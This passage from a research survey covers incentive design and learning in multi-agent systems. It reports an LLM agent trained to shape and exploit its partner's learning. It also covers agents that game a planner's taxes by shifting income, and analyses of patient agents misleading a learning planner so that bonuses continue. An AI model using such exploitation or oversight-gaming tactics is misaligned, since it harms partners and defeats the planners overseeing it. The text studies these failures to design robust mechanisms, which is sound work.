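An agent that can influence what its partner learns may use that influence to exploit the partner. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained language models to shape their partners' learning in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 1. A shaper played five episodes of 20 rounds against a partner that learned after every episode. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated its own policy only after all five episodes, to raise its total reward across them. Unlike LOLA, it didn't need access to its partner's parameters.

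Two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1 each. A shaper earned 3.96 per round, close to the maximum of 4, and its partner earned 0.10. The partner could have guaranteed at least 1 by always defecting, but it had learned to cooperate with an agent that almost never cooperated back.

The shaper did this gradually. It cooperated often at first, then cut back to a level that still kept its partner cooperating, and finally withdrew most of the remaining cooperation. Partners that were initially more inclined to defect needed encouragement for longer. In Chicken, the shaper went straight so often early on that its partner learned to swerve. Extra information alone didn't explain the exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both agents still defected when Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a count of the current episode's outcomes.

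Shaping helped both agents when their interests were closer. In Stag Hunt, nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hares, and the average reward was 1.30. With a shaper, both agents hunted the stag and earned 3.96 each. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where the shaper received 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, it led its partner to cooperate as well.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also tried rewarding the shaper with the sum of both agents' payoffs. The shaper ended up cooperating while its partner defected, even though it had the means to discipline a defector. Retaliating would have reduced the total from 4 to 2 in that round, so the shaper would have had to accept an immediate loss to teach its partner anything.

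These experiments used a small model, Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters, and games with only two actions, but they still show a gap in the case for reciprocity. Piche and colleagues froze their reciprocal agents before training partners against them, so no partner could change how they behaved. If an agent keeps learning from its encounters, a patient outside agent might be able to teach it to stop retaliating.

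### Agents that pay one another

Agents can also influence each other's learning with payments. In the 2020 paper that introduced Escape Room, Yang and colleagues gave every agent a second neural network that decides how much to pay each of the others for what they do. Each agent adjusts its payments much as MetaGrad's planner does, but to increase its own reward minus what it paid, rather than the group's total reward.

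Pairs of these agents learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In small versions of Escape Room, the agents that went through the door rewarded others for pulling the lever, and their total rewards came close to the best possible. In two-agent Cleanup, one agent cleaned while the other harvested apples and rewarded it for cleaning. Ordinary learners that could give rewards as an extra action did much worse, for the same reason that ordinary planners struggle to learn what rewards to give. A version in which agents estimated each other's policies also solved Escape Room, but more slowly, and the agents still needed to know what the others observed and earned.

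The payoffs were less equal when only one agent could pay the other. Suppose that agent offers its partner 1.1 for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 1. The partner earns 1.1 by cooperating with a defector, slightly more than the 1 it would earn by defecting, so it learns to cooperate. The payer defects, earning 4 and keeping 2.9 after the payment. When Yang and colleagues paired a paying agent with an ordinary learner, the learner likewise cooperated while the payer defected.

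An agent that rewards its partner for cooperating may stop once the partner has learned to cooperate. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) measured exploitation as how much better an agent would have done by learning alone. Chelărescu reduced the reward for leaving a two-agent Escape Room from 10 to 1.1, so that independent learners stayed put and earned 0. With incentives, one agent learned to pull the lever, at a penalty of 1, and the other went through the door. The second agent then stopped rewarding the first, which kept pulling the lever at a loss.

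To stop the exploitation, Chelărescu let agents reject payments. This worked, but it also ended the cooperation, and both agents went back to earning nothing. The game may have made this failure especially likely. An agent loses 1 by pulling the lever and the door gives 1.1, so both agents gain only if the payment is between 1 and 1.1. A larger reward would leave more room for a fair payment, but it would make exploitation harder to measure, because independent learners lose reward in the original game too.

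The agent that rewards its partner can also lose. In Cleanup, one of Chelărescu's agents earned about 100 by cleaning, while the harvester that rewarded it lost about 60. Independent learners earned 5 each, so the harvester would have been better off without the arrangement. Whenever the harvester tried to give less, the cleaner retaliated by no longer cleaning, which protected the cleaner but didn't lead to a fair exchange.

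Payments of a fixed size can also fail when the scale of rewards changes. A payment of 1.5 outweighs a gain of 1 from defecting, but not a gain of 2 after all rewards double. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with DRIVE, which bases payments on the differences between agents' rewards.

Under DRIVE, an agent that is doing at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the difference to its shaped reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. If there are several neighbours, only the lowest difference counts.

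Suppose one agent repeatedly defects against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The defector reports 4 and the cooperator's average is 0, so the difference is −4. The defector's shaped reward becomes 0 and the cooperator's becomes 4, which in effect swaps their payoffs. Against a cooperator, an agent now earns 3 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Against a defector, it earns 4 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating still earns more in both cases if every reward is doubled or has the same amount added to it.

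Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in coin-collecting games with two or four agents and in Harvest with twelve. During training, rewards rose steadily, shrank, jumped in steps or fluctuated. DRIVE maintained cooperation throughout, apart from brief dips when the fluctuating rewards came close to zero. Yang and colleagues' method maintained cooperation in the four-agent coin game but lost much of it in the other games. MATE, which uses incentives of fixed size, did as well as DRIVE when rewards were stable, but its cooperation fell in nearly every test with changing rewards.

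DRIVE solves the problem of scale but not the problem of outside agents. It depends on truthful reports, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could send false differences to penalise others without cause. An outside agent that ignores the protocol keeps its payoff of 4, and its partner receives nothing in return. If nobody follows the protocol, the agents return to ordinary learning and may all defect.

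### When exposure to outside agents matters

Reciprocity may need some central training, and *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, 2025) argues that agents can't avoid this by each learning to shape its own reward. In its experiment, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. Centrally trained agents used a shared network that saw the whole environment during training, while the others learned separately, with or without a learned reward of their own.

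| Training | Average reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 1.92 | 0.27 |
| Separate, with learned shaping | −24.20 | 0.89 |
| Separate, without learned shaping | −23.19 | 0.96 |

Central training scored far higher on reward but did worst on the task that the reward was meant to encourage. Akella suggests that the central agents found positions that reduced the total distance to the landmarks without covering them. But distance and collisions can only subtract from the reward, so a positive average must include bonuses that Akella added to help the agents learn. This makes the reward a doubtful measure of how well they coordinated. The experiment suggests that learned shaping adds little to separate training, though there were only three runs per method. Because the agents shared a goal, it doesn't show how either approach would handle a partner that gains by defecting.

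Piche and colleagues' experiments are more relevant, and they show that central training can produce conditional cooperators. The result depends on what the developer trains the agents to do. Using the same model and the same access to both players' rewards, the team produced some agents that defectors could exploit and others that mostly resisted exploitation.

The choice between reciprocal agents and agents trained on summed rewards depends on how often they will meet outsiders. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained on summed rewards earn 8.3 more than reciprocal agents when each meets its own kind, and 8.7 less when each meets a greedy partner. They therefore earn more on average unless nearly half of their encounters are with greedy outsiders. If the two failed Advantage Alignment runs are assumed to have earned 27.5 and are left out, the threshold falls to about 30 per cent. In a warehouse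 where one company trains every robot, the robots meet no outsiders, so training them to retaliate would lower their rewards.

That calculation treats the number of greedy outsiders as fixed, but on an open platform, other owners choose how to train their agents after seeing which kinds earn more. A greedy agent earns slightly more than a cooperator when its partner was trained on summed rewards (50.6 against 49.9) and much more when its partner is greedy (27.5 against 17.5). If owners copied whichever of these two agents earned more, greedy agents would take over however few there were at first. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, simulated selection similarly removed the one model that often cooperated without a mechanism.

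Reciprocal agents make reciprocity the better choice for a newcomer when they are common. A greedy agent earns 30.0 against a reciprocal agent, while another reciprocal agent earns 41.6. Greedy agents do slightly better against each other than a reciprocal agent does against them, but reciprocal agents stay ahead until about nine in ten agents are greedy. Choosing how to train an agent therefore resembles Stag Hunt, because reciprocity is stable once it is common but the first owner to train a reciprocal agent gains nothing.

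The case for reciprocity assumes that partners meet repeatedly and can see what the other did. If agents play each partner only once, tit-for-tat always cooperates and is as easy to exploit as an unconditional cooperator. Designers who expect such encounters need to give agents a record of each new partner's past behavior, or have both sides make a binding agreement before they act.

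## What a planner must know and pay, and how agents can game it

Most of the planners described so far knew the agents' payoffs or could observe their rewards, and the agents learned from the rewards they received without trying to game the planner. Supporters of central planners expect the approach to still work without these unusual advantages. Critics doubt it, because independently owned agents can hide their preferences and may work out how the planner reacts to them. Even with agents that didn't game it, Baumann and colleagues' planner did worse when it had to estimate values instead of calculating them.

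Economists call this kind of problem mechanism design. The designer starts from the outcome it wants and looks for rules under which self-interested agents will produce it. Rules are incentive compatible if agents do best by behaving as the designer intends. In Garrido-Merchán's terms, when agents game a reward, the designer has written rules that aren't incentive compatible.

### Regret and the steering problem

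Theorists often assume nothing about how agents learn except that they have low regret. An agent's regret is what it would have earned by always taking the single action that was best in hindsight, minus what it actually earned. Suppose an agent plays the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 0 and 1, and its partner hunts the stag in 60 rounds out of 100. Always hunting the stag would have earned the agent 240, and always hunting hares 220. An agent that tossed a coin each round would expect to earn 230, so its expected regret is 10, or 0.1 per round.

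A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round falls to zero as play continues. Its total regret may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, if total regret is the square root of the number of rounds, it is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

Low regret doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Two hunters who always hunt hares have no regret, because each earns 1 per round and would have earned 0 by hunting the stag alone. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, ask whether a planner can move such learners to a better equilibrium with payments that are never negative. (They call the planner a mediator, although it never acts for an agent.) The planner knows the whole game, including every agent's payoffs, and a limit on how fast the agents' regret can grow,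 but not how they choose their actions. It succeeds if the agents play the target equilibrium in almost every round and its average payment falls to zero.

A fixed total budget can't guarantee this, however large it is. Suppose the planner has 100 to spend and the hunters are hunting hares. To make that outcome unstable, it must offer more than 1 to a hunter who goes after the stag alone. One hunter can collect the payment and then go back to hares as soon as the offer disappears. Because each payment is more than 1, the money runs out after fewer than 100 of them, and the hunters can then hunt hares forever. The paid rounds add only a limited amount to their regret, so they still count as no-regret learners. Real learners might not behave this way, but the planner can't rule it out from the regret assumption alone.

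The average payment can still fall to zero if the total can grow. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the planner can pay an agent α for playing its part in the target equilibrium, and a further 1 if some other agent fails to play its part. The extra 1 covers anything the agent could lose because of the others, as in Monderer and Tennenholtz's scheme of promises. The agent therefore always earns at least α more by playing its part than by doing anything else.

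This limits how often a no-regret learner can depart from the target. Each departure adds at least α to its regret, so if its average regret is ε, it departs in at most a fraction ε/α of rounds. Ignoring constants such as the number of agents, the planner's average payment is then at most

α + ε/α,

where the first term is the regular bonus and the second is the compensation for departures. A large bonus is expensive in itself, while a small one allows more departures. The sum is smallest when α = √ε, which gives 2√ε. With an average regret of 0.01, the planner would set the bonus at 0.1 and pay at most about 0.2 per round.

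If total regret grows as √T over T rounds, ε shrinks as T^(−1/2), so the average payment and the share of departures both shrink as T^(−1/4). Halving both takes 16 times as many rounds, and total spending still grows as T^(3/4). If the planner has to work out the best equilibrium while it steers, halving both takes 64 times as many rounds.

These results apply only if the target is already an equilibrium. They cover Stag Hunt but not the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a planner that can't impose fines must keep paying agents to cooperate. Zhang and colleagues' planner can also steer agents to correlated equilibria, such as the one in Chicken, if it gives private advice as well as payments.

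### When the planner sees only what happened

In a game where agents act in sequence, the planner may see only the moves that occurred, not what an agent would have done in situations that never arose. Zhang and colleagues prove that in this case, no fixed cap on the payment per round is enough for every game.

Their example is a Stag Hunt with n hunters. Each hunter chooses without knowing which of two situations it is in. Usually, one hunter is alone and earns 1/2 for a hare and nothing for a stag. With probability 1/(n + 1), the hunters hunt as a group and choose in turn, starting from one picked at random. Each earns 1 if all choose the stag, but as soon as one chooses a hare, the hunt ends and no one earns anything.

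Suppose everyone is hunting hares and the planner wants to persuade one hunter to switch to stags. It can't pay for stags hunted alone, because it would have to keep paying for them after everyone had switched. It can pay a hunter who chose the stag in a group hunt that failed, but if the others all choose hares, the planner sees that choice only when that hunter goes first. That hunter is n times as likely to hunt alone as to go first in a group hunt, so the payment must exceed n/2 to make up for the 1/2 the hunter gives up when alone. With 100 hunters, the planner would have to offer more than 50 in a game where nobody can earn more than 1.

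Steering becomes possible again if the cap can grow with the number of rounds T, in proportion to T^(1/8). The average payment and the share of departures then shrink only in proportion to T^(−1/8), so halving them takes 256 times as many rounds.

### Learning what agents want while setting their incentives

Zhang and colleagues' planner starts out knowing every agent's payoffs. Three studies from 2026 drop that assumption. In all three, agents choose quantities, such as how much electricity to use, and the planner learns their preferences from how they respond to its charges. The planner's own regret measures how far outcomes fall short of what a fully informed planner would have achieved.

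Suppose a household uses 10 units of electricity when there is no charge, and 2 fewer units each time the charge per unit rises by 1. The planner wants it to use 6 units but doesn't know how strongly it responds to the charge. A trial charge of 1 lowers its use to 8, so the planner can work out that a charge of 2 will lower it to 6. If the records are noisy, the planner needs many trials, and each one moves the household away from the target.

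In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), the planner alternates between random trial charges and the charges that look best so far. It returns to trials whenever it has gathered too little information for the number of rounds that have passed. Its regret, the sum of squared distances from the desired quantities, grows no faster than about t^(2/3) after t rounds, so average regret per round approaches zero. The proof assumes that agents don't affect one another and that each immediately makes its best response to the current charge. The first assumption excludes social dilemmas, in which one agent's choice changes what another earns.

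*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), by the same researchers, removes the first of these restrictions, so agents may affect one another's costs. The planner's regret, measured as the sum of squared shortfalls, grows no faster than about √t. Squaring makes small shortfalls count for little, so the ordinary sum could still grow as fast as about t^(3/4), although its average would also fall to zero. The agents must play the Nash equilibrium for whatever charges the planner announces, and that equilibrium must be unique, as with the researchers' rule for reaching Pigou's tax. The method also works when agents respond to a slightly distorted version of the charge, if the planner can repeat each trial three times.

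*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents whose actions change a shared environment, such as countries whose pollution crosses borders. The planner knows how the environment works but not what the agents want. Instead of setting aside separate trial rounds, it adds small random changes to its payments and shrinks these changes over time. Average regret and the average gap between the taxes it collects and the subsidies it pays both fall to zero. But the guaranteed fall in regret is slow in complex environments. If n numbers describe the environment's state, the bound on average regret falls roughly as H^(−1/(2n+1)) over H repetitions of the game. Halving that bound takes 8 times as many repetitions when n is 1 and about two million times as many when n is 10.

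All three planners also know the general form of the agents' costs and estimate only the coefficients. Learning can be much harder when agents choose among separate actions and the planner has no such knowledge. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) proves that in some games of this kind, any planner that sees only the agent's actions has regret that grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the agent's payoffs.

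The agents in the three studies respond to each charge as if their response had no effect on later charges, so the guarantees do not cover an agent that responds falsely to mislead the planner.

### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, tested a planner on agents with hidden skills and more room for strategy. They built Gather-Trade-Build, the simulated economy in which Yang and colleagues later tested MetaGrad. It has four or ten agents, which earn different numbers of coins for each house they build. Each agent's reward rises with its after-tax income, but more slowly as it gets richer, and falls with the work it does.

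An episode lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. The planner can change the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each year. It can see trades and incomes but not skills. Zheng and colleagues trained it to maximize either productivity multiplied by equality or an average of the agents' rewards that gives more weight to agents with low incomes.

The agents and the planner both use reinforcement learning, the agents to maximise their reward under the current taxes and the planner to find the taxes that lead to the best results. Training is unstable because every change in taxes changes what the agents should do, and their response changes which taxes are best. Heavy taxes or labour costs early in training can also teach agents that working never increases their reward, so they stop exploring. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced labour costs gradually, and then taxes.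 The first taxes were highly random, so the agents learned to respond to a wide range of rates before the planner began to optimise those rates.

The agents specialised without being told to. Those with low building skill gathered and sold materials, and those with high skill bought materials and built houses.

Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with no taxes, a simplified US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of income and its elasticity, or how strongly incomes respond to tax. It is known to be optimal in a simple economy where 100 agents each made one decision, and there the planner learned nearly the same taxes. The table shows how much better the planner did than the formula in the main version of Gather-Trade-Build.

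| Planner's goal | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of rewards | Over 8% | 2% |
| Productivity × equality | Over 12% | 8.6% |

The planner also beat all three alternatives in four more scenarios, though one of the differences was not statistically significant. In these scenarios, water divided the map in two, and the scenarios differed in which of the ten agents started on the side with more resources. The comparison was fair to the formula because Zheng and colleagues tried many elasticity values and kept the one that worked best, about 3. A standard estimate from the agents' behaviour would have been 0.87.

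They attribute much of this mismatch to trade, which the formula ignores. When the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, only the most skilled of the four agents paid it. But that agent then bought fewer materials, prices fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less. A planner that learns from the whole economy can account for such effects without anyone describing them to it.

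The planner needed about a billion steps of simulated experience to learn its taxes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) finds that successes in this field depend on accurate simulators, and that the methods are brittle and sensitive to their settings. Zheng and colleagues also warn against applying their results to real economies. A planner of AI agents faces the equivalent risk that agents on a real platform will behave differently from those in its simulator.

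### Agents that shift their income between years

The high earners in Gather-Trade-Build learned to game the tax by alternating between high-income and low-income years. This put more of their income into brackets with low rates than a steady income would have.

This works whenever the tax rate falls at higher incomes. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on the first 10 coins earned in a year and 10 per cent on the next 10. An agent that earns 20 coins over two years pays 10 coins in tax if it earns 10 each year, but 6 if it earns all 20 in one year.

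| Income in the two years | Tax in year 1 | Tax in year 2 | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 and 0 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 0 | 6 |

If the two rates were swapped, the agent would owe 2 in tax on steady earnings and 6 on uneven earnings, so it would have no reason to shift its income. The learned taxes were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lower on those from 160 to 510, so agents could reduce their tax by making their earnings uneven. Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under the federal schedule, where rates only rise with income.

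The planner trained with agents that were free to shift their income, so its results already include the effects of this behaviour. Its taxes did better than the alternatives even though some agents avoided part of them. A designer could prevent the gaming by allowing only rates that rise with income, but would lose some of that advantage. Taxing average income over several years would also remove the benefit of shifting income, but the planner would respond more slowly to changes.

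### How a patient agent could keep a bonus alive

Agents can exploit the rules of a tax by shifting income, and they might also exploit the way a planner learns. Baumann and colleagues' planner rewarded cooperation while it was rare and switched to punishing defection once cooperation was common. A patient agent might notice this and withhold cooperation so that the rewards continue.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two agents might get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other agent gets 0. A simplified planner pays 1.5 for cooperating if anyone defected in the previous round, and otherwise fines defection 1.5. Cooperating then always earns an agent 0.5 more in the current round than defecting, so two agents that think only about the current round settle on cooperation and earn 3 each.

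Suppose one agent is patient and starts while the bonus is on offer. If it cooperates, it earns 4.5 once and 3 in every later round. If it always defects, the bonus never ends. Its short-sighted partner keeps cooperating, because cooperating earns 1.5 with the bonus and defecting would earn only 1. The patient agent then earns 4 in every round. Always defecting is the better plan for it if its discount factor is above 1/3. The planner then pays the partner 1.5 per round indefinitely, and half the population never cooperates.

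If both agents are patient, each earns a long-run payoff of 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. When only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other agent earns 1.5. This is a game of Chicken, so the planner has replaced one social dilemma with another.

This is an argument about a simplified planner, not an experimental finding. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) describes the same danger when an employer repeatedly hires the same worker, who may deliberately underperform when pay is low to get a raise. According to *Mitigating Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Contracts with Non-Myopic Agents* (2024), researchers have studied far-sighted agents much less than short-sighted ones.

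Experiments with learned planners have mostly used agents that don't try to influence them. Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville (2024), in *Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives*, simulated three factories that could buy parts from a cheap supplier with limited capacity or an expensive one with more. Without incentives, the factories overloaded the cheap supplier and delivered late. A learned manager that paid incentives for orders raised their average reward, before payments, from 0.505 to 0.617, and spent very little. The factories were ordinary learners, but Akatsuka and colleagues warn that cleverer agents might "try to exploit the manager".

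In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026) study a planner that learns one agent's private preference from noisy observations of its actions. The agent knows how the planner learns and can mislead it by departing from its best immediate response, as long as the sum of its squared departures over T rounds is at most C. They prove that the planner's regret grows in proportion to C once C exceeds log T, up to a maximum proportional to T. The planner's average loss per round therefore becomes negligible if the agent is honest, but not if the agent can keep manipulating at a steady rate.

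Any learning rule that quickly distinguishes between two similar types of agent also rewards one type for imitating the other, because the planner will soon treat the imitator as the type it imitates. Manipulation can sometimes help, though. In one of Güçlü and colleagues' examples, a small amount of it moved the planner's biased estimates closer to the truth.

### What fines, fixed rules and slower planners cost

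The simplest way to stop agents from withholding cooperation is to fine defection from the start. With a permanent fine of 1.5, a patient agent has no bonus to wait for, and defecting against a cooperator earns it 2.5 per round instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating. However, the planner must be able to collect fines and observe actions accurately. If it misreads one action in six, whether cooperation or defection, a defector's expected fine is only 1 higher than a cooperator's, which just cancels the gain from defecting and leaves no incentive to cooperate. A larger fine would restore the incentive, but cooperators would lose more whenever the planner wrongly fined them, and some might leave the platform.

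Fines can also be gamed if the planner has to learn how large they should be. Suppose the household in the electricity example bears a cost of (10 − x)²/4 from using only x units, which produces the responses described there. During the trial charge of 1, it could use 6 units instead of 8. This raises its total cost, including the charge, from 9 to 10, but the planner concludes that a charge of 1 is enough. The household can then go back to using 8 units at a total cost of 9 per round, rather than the 16 it would bear under the correct charge of 2. Vasileiou and colleagues' planners update their estimates only in trial rounds, so they wouldn't correct the charge until the next trial. If the household had to keep using 6 units to maintain the low charge, it would still bear only 10 per round, but the planner would at least get the outcome it wanted.

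If the planner publishes its rules and never changes them, agents have no reason to mislead it, since nothing they do can affect later incentives. But the planner then has to know enough about the agents' payoffs in advance, and it can't correct mistakes or adapt when the payoffs change. Fixed rules can also have loopholes, as the example with two tax rates shows.

An owner who controls several agents can exploit promises of payment that nobody is supposed to collect. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example of the fast and slow service providers, the planner promises 10 to the first agent if both agents choose the fast provider. An owner of both agents could send them both there, earn 3 from each, and collect the 10 from the planner. The owner would receive 16 in total, instead of the 10 that the agents earn on separate providers.

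A planner can also keep learning but react more slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, have a third party withhold each of the agent's actions from the planner for D rounds. If the agent can earn at most 1 per round and has discount factor γ, everything it could gain by misleading the planner is worth at most

γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + γᴰ⁺² + … = γᴰ/(1 − γ)

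to it now. It will therefore never give up more than this in the current round. The planner can make the amount as small as it likes by lengthening the delay, and then use a learning method that tolerates small errors in the agent's responses.

The planner keeps using poor incentives while it waits, and more patient agents require a longer delay. To keep the agent's possible gain below 0.05, the planner must wait 51 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 757 rounds if γ is 0.99. The simplest version handles a delay of D rounds by running D separate copies of the learning method, and the planner's regret can be D times as large as with a short-sighted agent. Haghtalab and colleagues found better methods for some problems, including setting a price for buyers whose demand is unknown, where patience adds a fixed amount to the regret instead of multiplying it. Their main methods require the planner to know how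 patient the agent is, and no delay would deter an agent that values future rewards as much as present ones.

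## Does changing an agent's objective override its autonomy, and who chooses the goal?

Even a planner that agents can't mislead may have no right to steer them. Critics who make this objection often appeal to autonomy, but the word has at least four meanings.

Engineers usually call an agent autonomous if it acts without central control while it is in use. A warehouse robot that chooses its own moves has this kind of autonomy, even if one company trained the whole fleet together. Autonomy can also mean that an agent keeps its own reward. McAleer and colleagues designed the Pareto mediator to preserve autonomy in another sense, the freedom to refuse mediation. A person who sends an agent to negotiate cares mainly about whether it still serves their interests.

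| Intervention | Acts without central control in use | Keeps its own reward | Can refuse | Serves its owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | Yes | No | No | Only if the owner wants the highest total |
| Parameter sharing | Yes | Yes, unless combined with a team reward | No | Partly, because training favours the average agent |
| Payments and fines | Yes | Yes, with additions and deductions | Bonuses, yes; fines, only by leaving | Yes, if the payments and fines reach the owner |
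| Information | Yes | Yes | Yes, by ignoring it | Yes, but withheld facts may cost the owner |
| Mediator | Not after delegating | Yes | Yes, but some mediators punish refusal | Yes, if the mediator knows what the owner wants |
| Contract | Yes | Yes, plus or minus agreed transfers | Before signing, not afterwards | Yes, if the agent can recognise a bad contract |

A developer who calls centrally trained agents autonomous and a critic who denies it can both be right if they mean different things by the word. A mediator takes over an agent's actions, while a team reward never does. Even so, the agent's owner may object less to the mediator than to the team reward, because the agent can choose whether to delegate to the mediator.

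### Whose objective is it?

The best argument for changing an agent's reward is that the agent had no objective until a designer gave it one. An apple in Cleanup is worth 1 to the agent that picks it because the researchers who built the game chose that number. If they reward each agent for everyone's apples instead, they replace one choice of theirs with another. Keeping the reward selfish is also a choice, and it predictably leaves the other agents worse off. When one company owns all the agents, changing their rewards doesn't override anyone. This argument would be weaker for an agent whose interests matter in their own right.

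When agents have different owners, the objection concerns the owners. Suppose a seller would accept any price above 60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to 100. A sale at any price in between gives them a combined gain of 40. An agent rewarded for that total learns to make the sale, but its reward doesn't depend on the price. It would sell for 61 as readily as for 99, though at 61 its owner gains only 1 and the buyer gains 39. The seller has good reason to use a different agent, and a platform that imposed this one would be overriding the seller.

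Defenders of shared goals can reply that the owners might all agree to them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both owners gain if their agents give enough weight to each other's reward. But either owner could gain even more by secretly keeping a selfish agent, so each would need to check how the other trained its agent. Such an agreement about training respects the owners because they consented to it. A platform that imposes shared goals can't claim the same merely because the outcome is better.

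The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, a call for research proposals, sides with the owners on who chooses an agent's goal. The foundation does not "expect to fund any work where agents share rewards", or work that assumes control over how every agent is designed or trained. It wants methods that succeed even when each agent is selfish. Yet it would fund central incentive design for such agents, especially methods that scale to very large numbers of them or to language models, and it encourages applicants to identify what kind of institution would be the designer. So the foundation objects to controlling the agents but accepts a central party that changes their incentives. This position is a judgement about which settings matter most, not evidence that shared rewards fail, and it has little bearing on a warehouse with one owner.

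Payments seem to respect both the agent's reward and its freedom to choose. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) presents them as a way to steer agents "without coercion". The payments in its model are never negative, so an agent that ignores them loses nothing. Fines are harder to defend this way, because a seller that depends on a large marketplace can't easily leave to avoid them. Even a bonus can harm another agent. If a planner pays one driver in Chicken enough to always go straight, that driver accepts freely, but the other has to swerve and earns only 1.

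### Total welfare or the worst-off agent

A designer who is entitled to intervene still has to choose a goal. Suppose three agents share a river and an orchard, as in Cleanup. If one agent cleans all the time, the two harvesters earn 12 each and the cleaner earns nothing. If all three take turns cleaning, they waste time moving back and forth, and each earns 7.

| Arrangement | Agents' rewards | Total | Lowest |
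|---|---|---|---|
| One agent always cleans | 12, 12, 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Agents take turns | 7, 7, 7 | 21 | 7 |
| One always cleans, and each harvester pays it 4 | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 8 |

Without payments, a designer who maximises total welfare chooses the permanent cleaner, while a designer who maximises the reward of the worst-off agent chooses taking turns. Gallego's experiments with Cleanup similarly produced permanent cleaners under the first goal and mostly rotation under the second. A designer could also compromise by giving the cleaner's reward extra weight. Taking turns becomes better once that reward counts more than 10/7 times as much as each other agent's.

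Payments can remove the conflict, since the last arrangement has the highest total and leaves everyone better off than taking turns. But this works only if the agents' owners all value whatever the agents use as money.

Adding up rewards also assumes they are comparable. If the third agent's developer had scored everything on a scale ten times as large, its 7 would count as 70, and taking turns would have the higher total, 84 to 24. An owner who knew the planner maximised the total would have a reason to inflate its agent's numbers.

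A reasonable-looking formula can also lead to policies that few people would accept. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of AI-designed rules for markets and public policy, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) give the example of the AI Economist. Its goal of productivity multiplied by equality led to marginal tax rates above 50 per cent at every income level, and as high as 80 per cent for people on lower incomes. They doubt that this would be politically acceptable.

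### When favouring one agent helps nobody

A planner that lets agents refuse can't pursue every goal. Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, study a regulator that taxes some agents and subsidises others. Each agent sets a quantity, such as how much to produce. The regulator maximises a weighted sum of the agents' own rewards, because it may care more about some agents than others. But its taxes and subsidies must add up to zero, and no agent may end up below a baseline, usually what it earned before the regulator intervened.

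Because the taxes and subsidies cancel out, the agents' final rewards have the same total as their own rewards. If no agent falls below its baseline, that total can't fall either:

Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ≥ Σᵢ fᵢ(b),

where fᵢ is agent i's own reward, x is the outcome the regulator wants and b is the baseline outcome. The difference between the two sides is the surplus, which the regulator can divide as it likes. Yan and colleagues prove that with three or more agents, this is the only limit on the regulator's choice of outcome. With two agents there is another, because whatever one agent pays, the other must receive, which leaves the regulator less freedom in designing the payments. The proof assumes that rewards vary smoothly with the quantities and that each agent has diminishing returns.

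This result implies that if the weights are very unequal, every agent, including the one the regulator favours, ends up with exactly its baseline reward. Yan and colleagues call this the agent priority paradox.

In one of their examples, which has two agents, the surplus is 8 when the agents' weights are equal and 7 when the first agent has twice the weight of the second. The surplus disappears when the second agent has more than about 71 per cent of the weight. The regulator then chooses an outcome that raises the second agent's reward by 7.3 and lowers the first agent's by the same amount, so the second has to hand over its entire gain to bring the first back to its baseline.

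The paradox arises because the regulator applies its weights to rewards before taxes and subsidies. In the same example, if it maximised the unweighted total and then gave the second agent the whole surplus of 8, the favoured agent would be better off and the other no worse off. A regulator that wants to help a particular agent should therefore give it a larger share of the surplus, which the scheme already allows.

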